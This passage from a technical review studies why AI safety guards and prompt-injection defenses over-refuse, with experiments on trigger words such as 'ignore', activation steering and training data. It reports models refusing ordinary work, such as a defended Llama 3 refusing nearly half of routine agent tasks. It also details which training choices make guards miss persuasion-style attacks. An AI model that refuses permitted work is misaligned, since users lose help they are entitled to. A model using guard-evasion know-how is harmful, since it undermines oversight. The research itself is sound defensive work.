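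| Mistral 7B with SecAlign | 2 (7%) | 20 (65%) |

The StruQ version of Llama 3 refused both kinds of text equally often. For example, it refused an instruction to override a default timeout, an ordinary software setting. The SecAlign version accepted text about overriding timeouts but refused advice on bypassing certificate checks in a development environment. Li and Zhao conclude that StruQ taught the model to react to single words, while SecAlign taught it to react to combinations of trigger words and security terms. They blame the training data, where words like "override" appear often in attacks and too rarely in harmless text.

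The defended models' refusal rates are probably higher here than they would be on a random sample of harmless documentation, because Li and Zhao chose the 61 samples that the original models completed and defended models refused. This selection also means that the original Llama 3 and Mistral refused none of them. Li and Zhao say they designed the set to reveal kinds of failure, not to measure overall performance.

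The samples also can't show that SecAlign's refusals depend on the combination of trigger words and security terms. Every sample contains a trigger word, so none tests security terms alone. A model that reacted to "certificate" and ignored "bypass" could produce the same results.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that trigger words are only part of the problem. The researchers gave the models 97 ordinary agent tasks, such as finding a report in a folder, and recorded each model's first step, before it had read any outside text. The original Llama 3 refused 1.0% of the tasks, while the SecAlign version refused 47.4%, about as often as it refused the documentation with security terms. SecAlign seems to have made the model more likely to refuse any task that uses tools, so some of its refusals of technical text may not be caused by the words.

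Meta's own SecAlign model, based on Llama 3.1, refused none of the 97 tasks at the first step, although 5.2% of its outputs were malformed. Training against prompt injection therefore doesn't always lead to over-refusal. But the Meta model differs from the other two in both its base model and its training, and we can't tell which difference prevented over-refusal.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) comes closer to an ablation of trigger words. It compares how often undefended models, defended models and guards refuse standard harmless prompts with how often they refuse harmless prompts that contain added attack vocabulary. The increase in refusals measures a trigger word's effect better than the refusal rate on samples chosen for being refused.

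### Refusal triggers without alarming words

Ordinary phrases can serve as shortcuts too, not just alarming words. A model that learns to refuse a harmful request may also associate the harmless phrases in it with refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these phrases refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless.

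The researchers studied main models, not guard models. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each training request while keeping its harmless content. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally and retrieving them. If GPT-4o refused to answer the new version, they repeated the process. They then produced three further versions, each less similar to the original than the last.

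The table shows how often two models refused these harmless requests before and after safety training. The first is a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses by default, and the second is Llama 2. The training data for both combined harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers, with a weight of 0.2 on the harmful requests.

| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
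|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One element may be dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Any elements may be dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Refusals fell as the requests became less like the training examples. For Llama 2, some of this decline was present before training, perhaps because the first versions still sounded suspicious. But the increase in refusals from training also shrank, from 45 percentage points in the top row to 29 in the bottom row. For Llama 3, it shrank from 68 to 43.

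Changing the wording while keeping the same people, objects and actions made almost no difference. If these models had relied on exact words, the results in the second row should have been noticeably lower. They seem to have learned to refuse a topic or situation, such as getting documents out of a filing cabinet, and removing a few words from a trigger list would not fix that. However, some important nouns probably stayed the same, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of individual words.

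Xue and colleagues also looked at the models' internal representations. They trained Llama 2 only on refusals and tested it on ordinary user questions. The questions it refused were closer to the stored refusal triggers than those it answered. This is a correlation in one model, and the researchers detected refusals by matching keywords, which can misjudge complex replies.

One of the study's own results is hard to explain by similarity to harmful requests. After safety training that used Alpaca, a general set of instructions, as its harmless data, the Llama 3 model refused 95.75% of grade-school maths problems, which have little in common with burglary or fake testimonials. The training must also have taught the model to refuse much more broadly, and this may explain some of the refusals in the table.

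Refusal triggers are a reasonable explanation for false flags in guards, but this has not yet been confirmed. A guard trained on the fake-testimonial request could learn to associate product videos with harm in the same way. But guards usually also train on many safe requests, so common phrases such as "Can you help me" should appear under both labels. Rare but harmless topics that appear only in unsafe examples are more likely to cause false flags.

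### Changing a guard's verdict without changing the text

The clearest causal test inside a guard examines blunt phrasing rather than single words. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) compared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Two human annotators checked 100 sets of these versions and judged that the aim stayed the same in 97% and 100% of them.

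All four guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged 40% of the indirect versions, 89% of the direct ones and 99% of the blunt ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones. Each guard kept the same threshold, set so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat messages. Bluntness affects the verdict, but comparing texts can't show what inside the guard produces the effect.

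Karne therefore changed Qwen3Guard's activations, the numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. This technique is called steering. For half of the requests, Karne subtracted the activations of the indirect version from those of the blunt version and averaged the differences. The average gives a direction *e* and a typical distance *s*. Karne then added a shift along this direction to the activations *h* of indirect requests from the other half:

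h′ = h + α × s × e

Karne took indirect requests that the main model, Gemma 4 31B, had answered and applied the shift at eight layers without changing the text. At α = 1, the shift has the same length as the average change from an indirect to a blunt request.

Three comparisons help interpret the result. The first applies a shift of the same size in a random direction. The second removes from *e* the part that lies along the guard's harm direction, which Karne had calculated from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The third computes the bluntness direction from 450 harmless chat requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions. The table shows the share of requests flagged.

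| Shift (α) | Bluntness | Bluntness, harm direction removed | Bluntness from harmless requests | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Shifting Qwen3Guard's activations by the full amount made it flag every request. A random shift had almost no effect, so disturbing the activations isn't enough. A direction computed only from harmless requests worked nearly as well as the original direction. In this guard, a change in activations that normally accompanies blunter wording can cause an unsafe verdict by itself.

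It is less clear whether the guard represents bluntness separately from harm. The direction from harmless requests raised Karne's internal measure of harm by 3.8 standard deviations, slightly more than the 3.3 from the original direction. This guard apparently represents blunt harmless text as more harmful, at least on that measure. When Karne removed the harm direction, the measure hardly moved, but the guard still flagged 85% of requests at a full shift. This suggests that bluntness also affects the verdict in another way. Karne cautions that removing one direction may leave information about harm elsewhere, and that the test covers one guard and one kind of intervention.

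The direction may also reflect more than bluntness. The indirect versions had a median length of 46 tokens, compared with 32 for the blunt ones. An LLM wrote nearly all the indirect versions, while about half the blunt ones were original prompts from existing test sets. Some of the shift could therefore come from length or the style of machine-written text. Repeating the test with versions matched for length and origin would help separate these factors.

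The experiment's main limitation as evidence about over-refusal is that every steered request was harmful. The additional flags were therefore correct, so the results identify a mechanism by which bluntness could cause false flags but don't directly show that it does.

Karne tested 2,000 harmless chat messages in their original wording and in an indirect version. Qwen3Guard falsely flagged 1.4% of the originals and 0.6% of the indirect versions. For Llama Guard 3, the rates were 1.9% and 0.5%. Indirect wording cut the false flag rate by more than half for both models, although the rates were already low. Karne also reports that retraining can make Qwen3Guard's verdicts depend less on wording.

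A blunt question containing an alarming word does not always trigger a false flag. At the same thresholds, Qwen3Guard flagged only 0.4% of XSTest's 250 safe questions, Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.6% and WildGuard flagged none. Many of the 250 are short and plain, such as the one about killing a Python process. The guards may have learned to distinguish killing a process from killing a person, or their developers may have trained them on similar questions, as WildGuard's did. Testing the guards on new blunt, harmless questions about topics absent from XSTest would help distinguish the two explanations.

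## What training-data ablations show

If shortcuts in the training data cause false flags, changing the data should change a guard's false-positive rate even when the base model and training method stay the same. Experiments on several guards support this. In these experiments, the amount of data matters less than which kinds of text appear under each label, and some harmless examples make a guard worse.

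### More examples made one guard more cautious

Huang and colleagues varied the training data of GuardAdvisor, the guard they built for their soft gate. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose LLM, and trained it in two stages on about 200,000 labelled requests, roughly half of them harmful. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce each request's label and a written explanation.

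Training GuardAdvisor on more examples in this stage raised its accuracy on harmful inputs and lowered it on harmless ones, while the average of the two hardly changed. The extra examples seem to have made the model more likely to flag requests, much as lowering a threshold would, without making it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Huang and colleagues think that fine-tuning mainly teaches surface patterns, and the contents of the training set make this plausible. About 85% of the harmless examples are exam questions, maths problems, trivia, coding tasks and everyday instructions from general datasets. Two-thirds of the harmful examples come from WildJailbreak, which contains many requests disguised to get past safety training. A model could separate most of the harmless examples from the harmful ones by recognising the type of prompt, such as a maths problem. This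 would not help much on the test, because about 70% of its harmless prompts come from ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, which include real chat messages and harmless requests written in the style of attacks.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the guard writes several answers to each request and receives a reward for each one. Another LLM gives an answer a reward of 1 if the label is correct and the explanation supports it, and 0 otherwise. (A simpler reward, based on matching keywords, failed because the guard could score well by labelling a request harmful and then explaining why it was harmless.) The training method compares each answer with the others in its group:

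advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero, and the guard learns nothing from that request.

This may explain why the guard became less accurate on harmless test prompts when the harmless requests in the second stage resembled those from the first, despite earning nearly perfect rewards in training. Familiar harmless requests would have given it almost nothing to learn from, while any harmful requests it still got wrong would have continued to push it towards flagging. The team therefore added harmless datasets that the guard had not seen during fine-tuning.

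### Telling a trade-off from a better classifier

The ablation adds these changes one after another. The last column is the average of the two accuracies.

| Training | Harmless inputs | Harmful inputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 68.99% | 97.78% | 83.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with one new harmless dataset | 75.24% | 95.95% | 85.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with seven new harmless datasets | 87.53% | 84.28% | 85.9% |
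| Seven new datasets and balanced categories | 95.08% | 85.95% | 90.5% |

The first step changes the training method as well as the data, so going from one new dataset to seven is a cleaner comparison. That change mostly traded errors on harmless inputs for errors on harmful ones. Accuracy rose by 12.3 percentage points on harmless inputs and fell by 11.7 on harmful ones, which on this test set is about 700 fewer errors on harmless prompts and 360 more on harmful ones. This might suit a product that rarely receives harmful requests, but a stricter threshold might have had a similar effect without new data.

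Balancing the categories, by contrast, improved accuracy on both harmful and harmless inputs. The 1.7-point gain on harmful inputs could be chance, since there were only 3,063 harmful prompts, but the classifier still improved because false flags fell sharply without a loss of recall. The paper doesn't specify which categories the team balanced or in what proportions.

Small differences in the average need more caution, because changing the threshold alone can change the average. For the classifier in *CT0*, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the same average by about 1.5 points. The 2.2-point gain in GuardAdvisor's first step is not much larger.

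### Leaving out one source at a time

In an earlier data ablation, from 2024, Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard on four sources together, then retrained it four times, leaving out a different source each time. The table gives F1 on prompts. "Attack-style" prompts use the disguises that people use to get around safety training.

| Source left out | Public test sets, average | WildGuardTest, attack-style | WildGuardTest, all |
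|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 85.5% | 88.9% |
| Machine-written attack-style prompts | 84.6% | 77.1% | 84.4% |
| Machine-written plain prompts | 83.6% | 85.7% | 89.8% |
| Real user messages | 83.9% | 84.6% | 88.7% |
| Prompts written by annotators | 84.8% | 84.5% | 86.8% |

Leaving out a training source usually reduced performance most on test prompts of the same kind, and even a small source could have a large effect if no other source resembled it. Removing the attack-style prompts lowered F1 on attack-style test prompts by 8.4 points. Removing the real user messages, which are only about 2% of the training examples, lowered F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, which also consists of real messages.

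Rao and colleagues conclude that every source is essential for high performance across tasks, although one measure, F1 on WildGuardTest, rose slightly without the plain prompts.

These results can't show which source prevents false flags, because F1 combines false flags with misses. Suppose a guard makes about 15 errors on 100 harmful prompts and about 15 on 100 harmless ones, for an F1 of 85.5%. F1 would fall to 77.1% if either false flags rose to 36 or misses rose to 28.

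A second difficulty is that Rao and colleagues removed two kinds of plain prompt together: WildGuard's hard negatives and plainly worded harmful requests. Hard negatives are harmless training examples chosen because they look harmful. Here they are the prompts modelled on XSTest and others that discuss sensitive topics safely. An ablation of the hard negatives alone would have kept the harmful requests and reported the false-positive rate separately.

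### Writing harmless examples around trigger words

A more targeted approach is to find a guard's trigger words and add harmless examples that contain them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, describe a way to do this for prompt-injection detectors. The guard was originally named InjecGuard, and the details here come from the 2024 version of the paper, *InjecGuard*. The procedure has four steps:

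1. Train the guard in the usual way on harmless texts and injection attacks.
2. Give the trained guard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the guard flags is a trigger word.
3. Have an LLM write 1,000 harmless texts that each contain one, two or three of the flagged tokens, and check that the texts are harmless.
4. Add these texts to the training data with the label "safe", and train the guard again from the beginning.

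The second step finds the words that this guard reacts to, so developers don't have to guess them. If it picks a harmless word like "book" by mistake, the result is only another harmless example about books.

The team also tested adding 435 machine-written attacks in formats that were rare in the original data, such as emails, web pages and spreadsheets. They trained the guard with neither addition, with each one alone and with both. The table shows false-positive rates and recall, calculated from each version's accuracies.

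| Training data | False-positive rate, NotInject | False-positive rate, other harmless text | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With attacks in rare formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With harmless trigger-word texts | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
| With both | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Training on the 435 attacks increased recall by almost six points but also raised the false-positive rate on NotInject by 11 points. False positives may have risen because the attacks added attack vocabulary under the unsafe label without any harmless examples to offset it.

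The trigger-word texts reduced false flags with or without the new attacks, and recall rose by 1.4 points in both cases. These trigger-word texts must therefore have improved the classifier.

Retraining from scratch was important. When the team instead continued training the existing guard with the new texts, its false-positive rate on NotInject fell only from 35.7% to 31.9%. A general method for removing shortcuts from earlier research reduced the rate to 13.3%, almost as low as with the trigger-word texts, but recall fell from 76.0% to 65.5%.

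More texts were not always better:

| Harmless trigger-word texts | False-positive rate, NotInject | False-positive rate, other harmless text | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 71.1% |

The first 500 texts improved all three measures. Increasing the number from 1,000 to 2,000 reduced false flags on NotInject by another five points but lowered recall by six points. With too many harmless examples, the guard may start to treat words like "ignore" as a sign of safety, even though they are still useful evidence of an attack. The team chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the same test sets used for the final results, so those results may slightly overstate the guard's performance.

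The fall on NotInject probably also overstates how well the method would work elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the NotInject prompts and the new training texts, using the same instructions, so the guard may have learned to recognise that style of harmless text as well as to rely less on trigger words. On a separate collection of harmless prompts that look like attacks, the false-positive rate fell by much less, from 12.1% to 8.9%. The finished guard still flagged 24% of the harmless prompts taken from WildGuard's test data. XSTest can't provide an independent check, because all 450 of its prompts were in the training data.

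More fundamentally, testing tokens one at a time can reveal that a guard reacts to "ignore", but not that it reacts to a topic, a combination of words or an indirect way of asking.

### Matching the wording of harmful and harmless examples

Karne tested for shortcuts in phrasing by training Qwen3Guard on different combinations of harmful and harmless text. The harmful text came from 450 of the 647 requests described earlier, and Karne kept the other 197 for testing. Karne trained each version three times and averaged the results.

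After training, Karne reset each version's threshold so that it again flagged 1% of ordinary chat messages. This prevented any version from raising its recall simply by flagging more messages overall.

The training sets use these kinds of text:

- "Original wording" means the harmful requests as they appeared in their source datasets.
- "Three wordings" means the indirect, direct and blunt versions of each text, for both the harmful requests and 450 ordinary chat messages.
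- "OR-Bench" means 1,350 prompts from that over-refusal benchmark, added as hard negatives.
- "Trigger-word requests" are 450 safe requests with alarming words, each also in three wordings.

In the table of false-positive rates, "ordinary" and "indirect" refer to 2,000 chat messages in their original wording and in an indirect version.

| Harmful training text | Harmless training text | Ordinary | Indirect | XSTest |
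|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | None | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Original wording | Ordinary messages | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Original wording | Ordinary messages, OR-Bench | 0.4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Three wordings | Ordinary messages | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings, OR-Bench | 1.3% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings, trigger-word requests | 0.9% | 1.3% | 6.8% |
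| Three wordings | Trigger-word requests only | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The next table gives recall for the same versions. The first column is recall on 105 indirect harmful requests that the main model, Gemma 4 31B, answers. The second is average recall over 24 outside test sets, which include requests with persuasive arguments, translations, ciphers and disguised attacks.

| Harmful training text | Harmless training text | Indirect requests | Outside tests |
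|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | None | 23.8% | 44.2% |
| Original wording | Ordinary messages | 42.2% | 46.1% |
| Original wording | Ordinary messages, OR-Bench | 3.5% | 33.4% |
| Three wordings | Ordinary messages | 97.8% | 64.0% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings | 88.9% | 55.3% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings, OR-Bench | 91.4% | 44.1% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings, trigger-word requests | 90.2% | 53.1% |
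| Three wordings | Trigger-word requests only | 40.0% | 18.0% |

Training on harmful requests in their original wording, with ordinary messages as the harmless examples, increased recall but taught the guard to rely on vocabulary. Ordinary messages rarely contain words like "kill", so the guard saw such words almost only in unsafe examples. It then flagged about 34 of XSTest's 250 safe questions, up from one. Its false-positive rate on ordinary messages fell at the same time, so a developer who tested only on those messages would have missed the problem.

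Adding the indirect and blunt versions of the harmful requests raised recall on indirect requests to 97.8%, but the guard then falsely flagged 16.1% of harmless messages in indirect wording, because the training data contained indirect wording only in unsafe examples. When Karne gave the harmless messages the same three wordings, that rate fell to 1.1%, while recall on indirect harmful requests fell by a fairly small amount, to 88.9%.

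The same changes had similar effects on Llama Guard 3. Its false-positive rate on indirect harmless messages rose to 38.3% when only the harmful requests had three wordings, and fell to 1.3% when the harmless messages had them too. Its vocabulary problem was larger than Qwen3Guard's, as it still flagged 29.6% of XSTest's safe questions after the matching.

### When hard negatives backfire

Adding OR-Bench prompts to the version with matched wordings reduced the false-flag rate on XSTest only from 9.4% to 8.3%, or about three questions. Recall on the outside tests fell from 55.3% to 44.1%, which eliminated the entire gain over the original guard. On requests that use persuasion, such as an appeal to expert authority, recall fell from 36.1% to 3.5%, below the original guard's 8.1%. The false-flag rate on ordinary messages did not clearly fall. It was 0.8% before the prompts were added, and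 afterward it was 1.3% in Karne's main results and 0.7% in an appendix.

The trigger-word requests and the OR-Bench prompts each added 1,350 harmless texts to the same matched examples, and both versions of the guard trained for the same number of steps. The version trained with trigger-word requests caught 53.1% of harmful requests in the outside tests, nine points more than the OR-Bench version, and flagged slightly fewer XSTest questions. The OR-Bench version's loss of recall therefore came from the kind of hard negative, not the number of harmless examples.

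According to Karne, OR-Bench prompts are indirect requests close to harmful topics, and persuasion attacks are written in much the same way, so the guard learns that this style is safe whether or not the request is. The proportions in the training data fit this explanation. As with the word "exploit", the guard's classification of this style depends on the share of such examples labeled unsafe.

A share of 50% would make indirect wording useless as a clue. In the table, every OR-Bench prompt counts as indirect, while ordinary messages and original harmful requests count as direct, though this split is only approximate. The totals include repeats because Karne duplicated some harmful examples to balance the two labels.

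| Harmful and harmless training text | Indirect harmful | Indirect harmless | Unsafe share | Recall, outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wordings; ordinary messages | 450 | 0 | 100% | 64.0% |
| Three wordings; three wordings | 450 | 450 | 50% | 55.3% |
| Three wordings; three wordings and trigger-word requests | 900 | 900 | 50% | 53.1% |
| Three wordings; three wordings and OR-Bench | 900 | 1,800 | 33% | 44.1% |
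| Original wording; ordinary messages and OR-Bench | 0 | 1,350 | 0% | 33.4% |

Recall on the outside tests falls as the unsafe share falls. In the bottom row, where indirect wording appears only in safe examples, the guard also catches only 3.5% of the indirect harmful requests from Karne's own set. It catches 91.4% of those requests when trained with OR-Bench and matched wordings, because that training data includes harmful requests rewritten in the same way. The damage appears in styles that the harmful training examples don't cover, so a test set built like the training data would not have revealed it.

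The pattern is based on a few training sets for one guard, and Karne did not repeat the OR-Bench comparison on Llama Guard 3. The OR-Bench prompts also differ from the trigger-word requests in topic and origin. Mislabelled prompts are a less likely explanation, because at the 1.8% rate Cui and colleagues calculated, only about 24 of the 1,350 would have the wrong label.

Hard negatives help when they stop a guard model from treating a surface feature as a sign of harm, without teaching it to treat that feature as a sign of safety. The harmless texts in *InjecGuard* did this for trigger words, at least up to about 1,000 texts, because the same words remained common in attacks. To get the same effect with OR-Bench prompts, developers would need harmful examples in the same indirect, persuasive style, and probably in similar numbers.

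Hard negatives also can't replace ordinary harmless text. When trigger-word requests were the only harmless examples, the guard flagged almost no XSTest questions, but it gave 7% to 11% of ordinary chat messages a score close to 1. To keep false flags on those messages at 1%, Karne had to raise the threshold to 0.9995, and recall on the outside tests dropped to 18.0%. Ordinary text can also fail if it comes from a different source than the messages used to set the threshold. When the two came from different chat collections in an earlier version of the experiment, the threshold rose above 0.99 for every version of the guard, and the one trained on original harmful requests did worse than the untrained guard.

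Adding more trigger-word requests made little difference. With 1,500 instead of 450, the false-positive rate on XSTest was 6.7% instead of 6.8%, and recall on the outside tests fell from 53.1% to 50.6%. Karne had more success with a penalty for changing the original guard's verdicts on harmless text:

loss = −log(probability of the correct label) + w × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new guard's verdict probabilities and the original guard's, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The second term applies only to harmless examples. With w = 1, the XSTest rate fell from 6.8% to 4.8%, while recall on the outside tests hardly changed, at 52.4%.

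Even the retrained guard is not clearly better than the original for every use. Karne also tested the original Qwen3Guard with a lower threshold, set to flag 2% of ordinary messages instead of 1%. It then caught 53% of harmful requests in the outside tests, about the same as the retrained guard, and flagged only 1.6% of XSTest's safe questions. But it caught just 45% of the indirect harmful requests, compared with 88% for the retrained guard, so retraining was worthwhile for catching those.

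## The guard's own instructions and its decision threshold

A company that can't retrain its guard can still edit the guard's prompt to change what counts as unsafe, or move its threshold to change how high a score must be before the guard flags a text. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) makes both configurable per request, so a creative-writing site could switch off a filter for political content.

### What a guard's prompt contains

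Llama Guard's prompt contains, in order, the task (to judge either the user or the assistant), the policy text, the conversation and the output format. In Inan and colleagues' example, the policy's entry for violence and hate has a "should not" list, which includes encouraging them, and a "can" list, which includes discussing them. After an unsafe verdict, the guard must add a second line with the numbers of the violated categories.

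Changing the task line can reverse the verdict. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct verdict is "safe" for the user's message and "unsafe" for the assistant's reply, which falls under criminal planning.

Guards don't always follow the task line. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, paired 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts with a reply of a single space, and told the guards to judge only the reply. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after the harmless prompts and 16.4% after the harmful ones. It was largely judging the prompt, so as an output guard it might block a harmless reply because of the prompt before it.

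### One request under two definitions

Suppose a novelist asks a chat assistant, "Write a scene in which a knight kills his rival in a sword fight." Llama Guard's category for violence and hate covers hateful statements and those that "encourage or could help people plan or engage in violence". The scene would fit neither description, so a guard that applied the definition literally would pass the request.

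The violence category in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) is broader, covering both instructions for violence and "depictions of violence". Under the policy, a request is harmful if it is an attempt to elicit a harmful reply, so a guard that applied these definitions literally would flag the novelist's request.

The novelist would see an over-refusal, but the guard would have classified the request correctly under its policy, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help. The company would have to narrow the category, for example by making an exception for fiction. A guard's verdict also depends on what it learned in training, so a new definition may not have the intended effect.

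### Changing the policy while the weights stay fixed

Researchers can test how closely a guard follows its policy text by changing the text while keeping the weights fixed. Inan and colleagues did this with Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation test set of 1,680 prompts. With its own categories in the prompt, Llama Guard had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.837. Replacing them with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions raised this to 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 that OpenAI's own service scored.

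The examples included hard negatives, which may have reduced false flags. But the researchers added harmful examples at the same time, and the measure doesn't separate false flags from misses.

*LPG* (2026) reports a more demanding test of two general-purpose models, Qwen3-4B with and without written reasoning, and a specialised guard, DynaGuard 8B. For each harmful text, the researchers deleted only the rule that the text broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases without written reasoning and in 82% with it. DynaGuard switched in only 36%.

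When the researchers deleted the whole policy, all three models mostly answered "safe". DynaGuard therefore rarely flags text without a policy, but its verdict often doesn't depend on the particular rule that the text breaks. If a company deletes a category to stop false flags, such a guard may keep flagging the same texts. Qwen3-4B's better result may come partly from a general tendency to answer "safe", because its F1 without written reasoning was only 26.9% even with the full policy. The three models did not include Llama Guard, whose training included this kind of deletion. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) also concludes that, for guards that judge images, recognising unsafe content and adapting to a changed policy are different capabilities.

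OpenAI trained its two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, to reason from whatever policy the prompt contains (*gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them when developers have too few examples to train a classifier for each risk and explainable labels matter more than speed.

The evidence for this ability is modest. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal multi-policy test, against 43.2% for GPT-5. These figures don't show how a model's verdicts change when a customer edits the policy, or how many errors were false flags. TechInformed, citing OpenAI's report, notes that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

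### Small changes in policy wording

The most careful test of policy wording concerns general-purpose LLMs that judge records of what AI agents did. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave the same records to GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 with different versions of a safety policy. Some rewrites kept the meaning, and three annotators checked that they did. Because a model can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, the researchers subtracted this background rate:

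excess flip rate = share of verdicts changed by the rewrite − share changed by repeating the same prompt

Rewriting the rules without changing their meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the background rate. For three of the four judges, the most disruptive rewrite moved exceptions from the individual rules into a separate section at the front. An exception for fiction could therefore work differently depending on where the company puts it. For a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrites that kept the meaning changed no more verdicts than the background rate.

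The researchers also compared a strict policy, which used phrases such as "any violation", with a lenient one that covered the same risks but used phrases such as "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

In Weng and colleagues' results, real changes in strictness affect the judges several times more than meaningless rewrites do. This is weak support for their conclusion that the judges react about as strongly to both. The 32% to 71% range is probably higher than it would be on a typical sample, because half of the records they drew from their main source were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the source as a whole.

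### Cautions addressed to the guard

A developer might add a sentence to the guard's prompt such as "Do not flag a text only because it mentions violence", or the reverse, "If in doubt, flag the text." None of the experiments above measures an input guard's false-positive rate with and without one such sentence, so their effect on over-refusal and recall is unknown.

The strict and lenient policies come closest to isolating the effect of a caution in a guard's instructions, but they differ in several phrases at once, and the judges read agent records. Llama Guard's "can" list already works as a caution, but Inan and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Studies of reminders to main models can't show this effect either, because a main model writes a whole reply, while a guard only chooses a label.

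A suitable test would run the same guard with and without the caution on ordinary messages, harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and harmful prompts. It would also need a neutral sentence of similar length as a control, since any change to the prompt can shift verdicts. If the caution reduced false flags, the researchers would still have to check whether a higher threshold had the same effect on both false flags and missed harmful prompts, in which case the caution would have no advantage over changing the threshold.

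### Qwen3Guard's middle label

Qwen3Guard labels content "controversial" when its harmfulness depends on context or on the product's policy. Strict mode treats this content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

The Qwen Team had few examples that people had labelled controversial, so it assigned the label automatically. It split the training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one flagged text more readily than the other. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked the texts on which the two classifiers disagreed as controversial. The label therefore identifies texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which people may or may not find controversial.

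The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter guard. The last two test sets contain only harmful prompts, so false flags are impossible and recall can be calculated from the published F1 scores as F1 / (2 − F1).

| Test set and measure | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, F1 | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI moderation set, F1 | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Aegis, F1 | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| WildGuardTest, F1 | 88.9% | 85.6% |
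| SimpleSafetyTests, recall | 99% | 95% |
| HarmBench, recall | 100% | 97% |

Loose mode misses only a few more of the plainly harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, but it can miss many more harmful texts when they are less clear-cut. In tests by Harsh and colleagues, loose mode removed most of the false flags but lowered recall by 37 points.

Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, plus the controversial texts, so the F1 scores also limit the possible false-positive rates on ToxicChat. If the Qwen Team used the same 362 harmful and 2,491 harmless prompts as Liu and colleagues, the false-positive rate was between 5% and 13% in strict mode and at most 6% in loose mode. By ToxicChat's labels, no more than about a quarter of the controversial prompts were harmful. The same calculation for Aegis, with 233 harmful and 126 harmless prompts, gives at least two-thirds. Whether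 it is usually right to treat controversial prompts as unsafe therefore depends on the dataset's policy.

Which mode scores higher also varies across test sets in other languages. On RTP-LX, the 8-billion-parameter guard's average F1 over 30 less common languages is 83.9% in strict mode and 43.9% in loose mode. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a multilingual comparison in which loose mode scores 87.1 and strict mode scores 78.9.

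The Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0% on English prompts uses whichever mode scored better on each test set. A company has to choose one mode before it knows how its requests would be labelled. With a fixed mode, the average is 86.2% in strict mode and 86.3% in loose mode, both slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0%.

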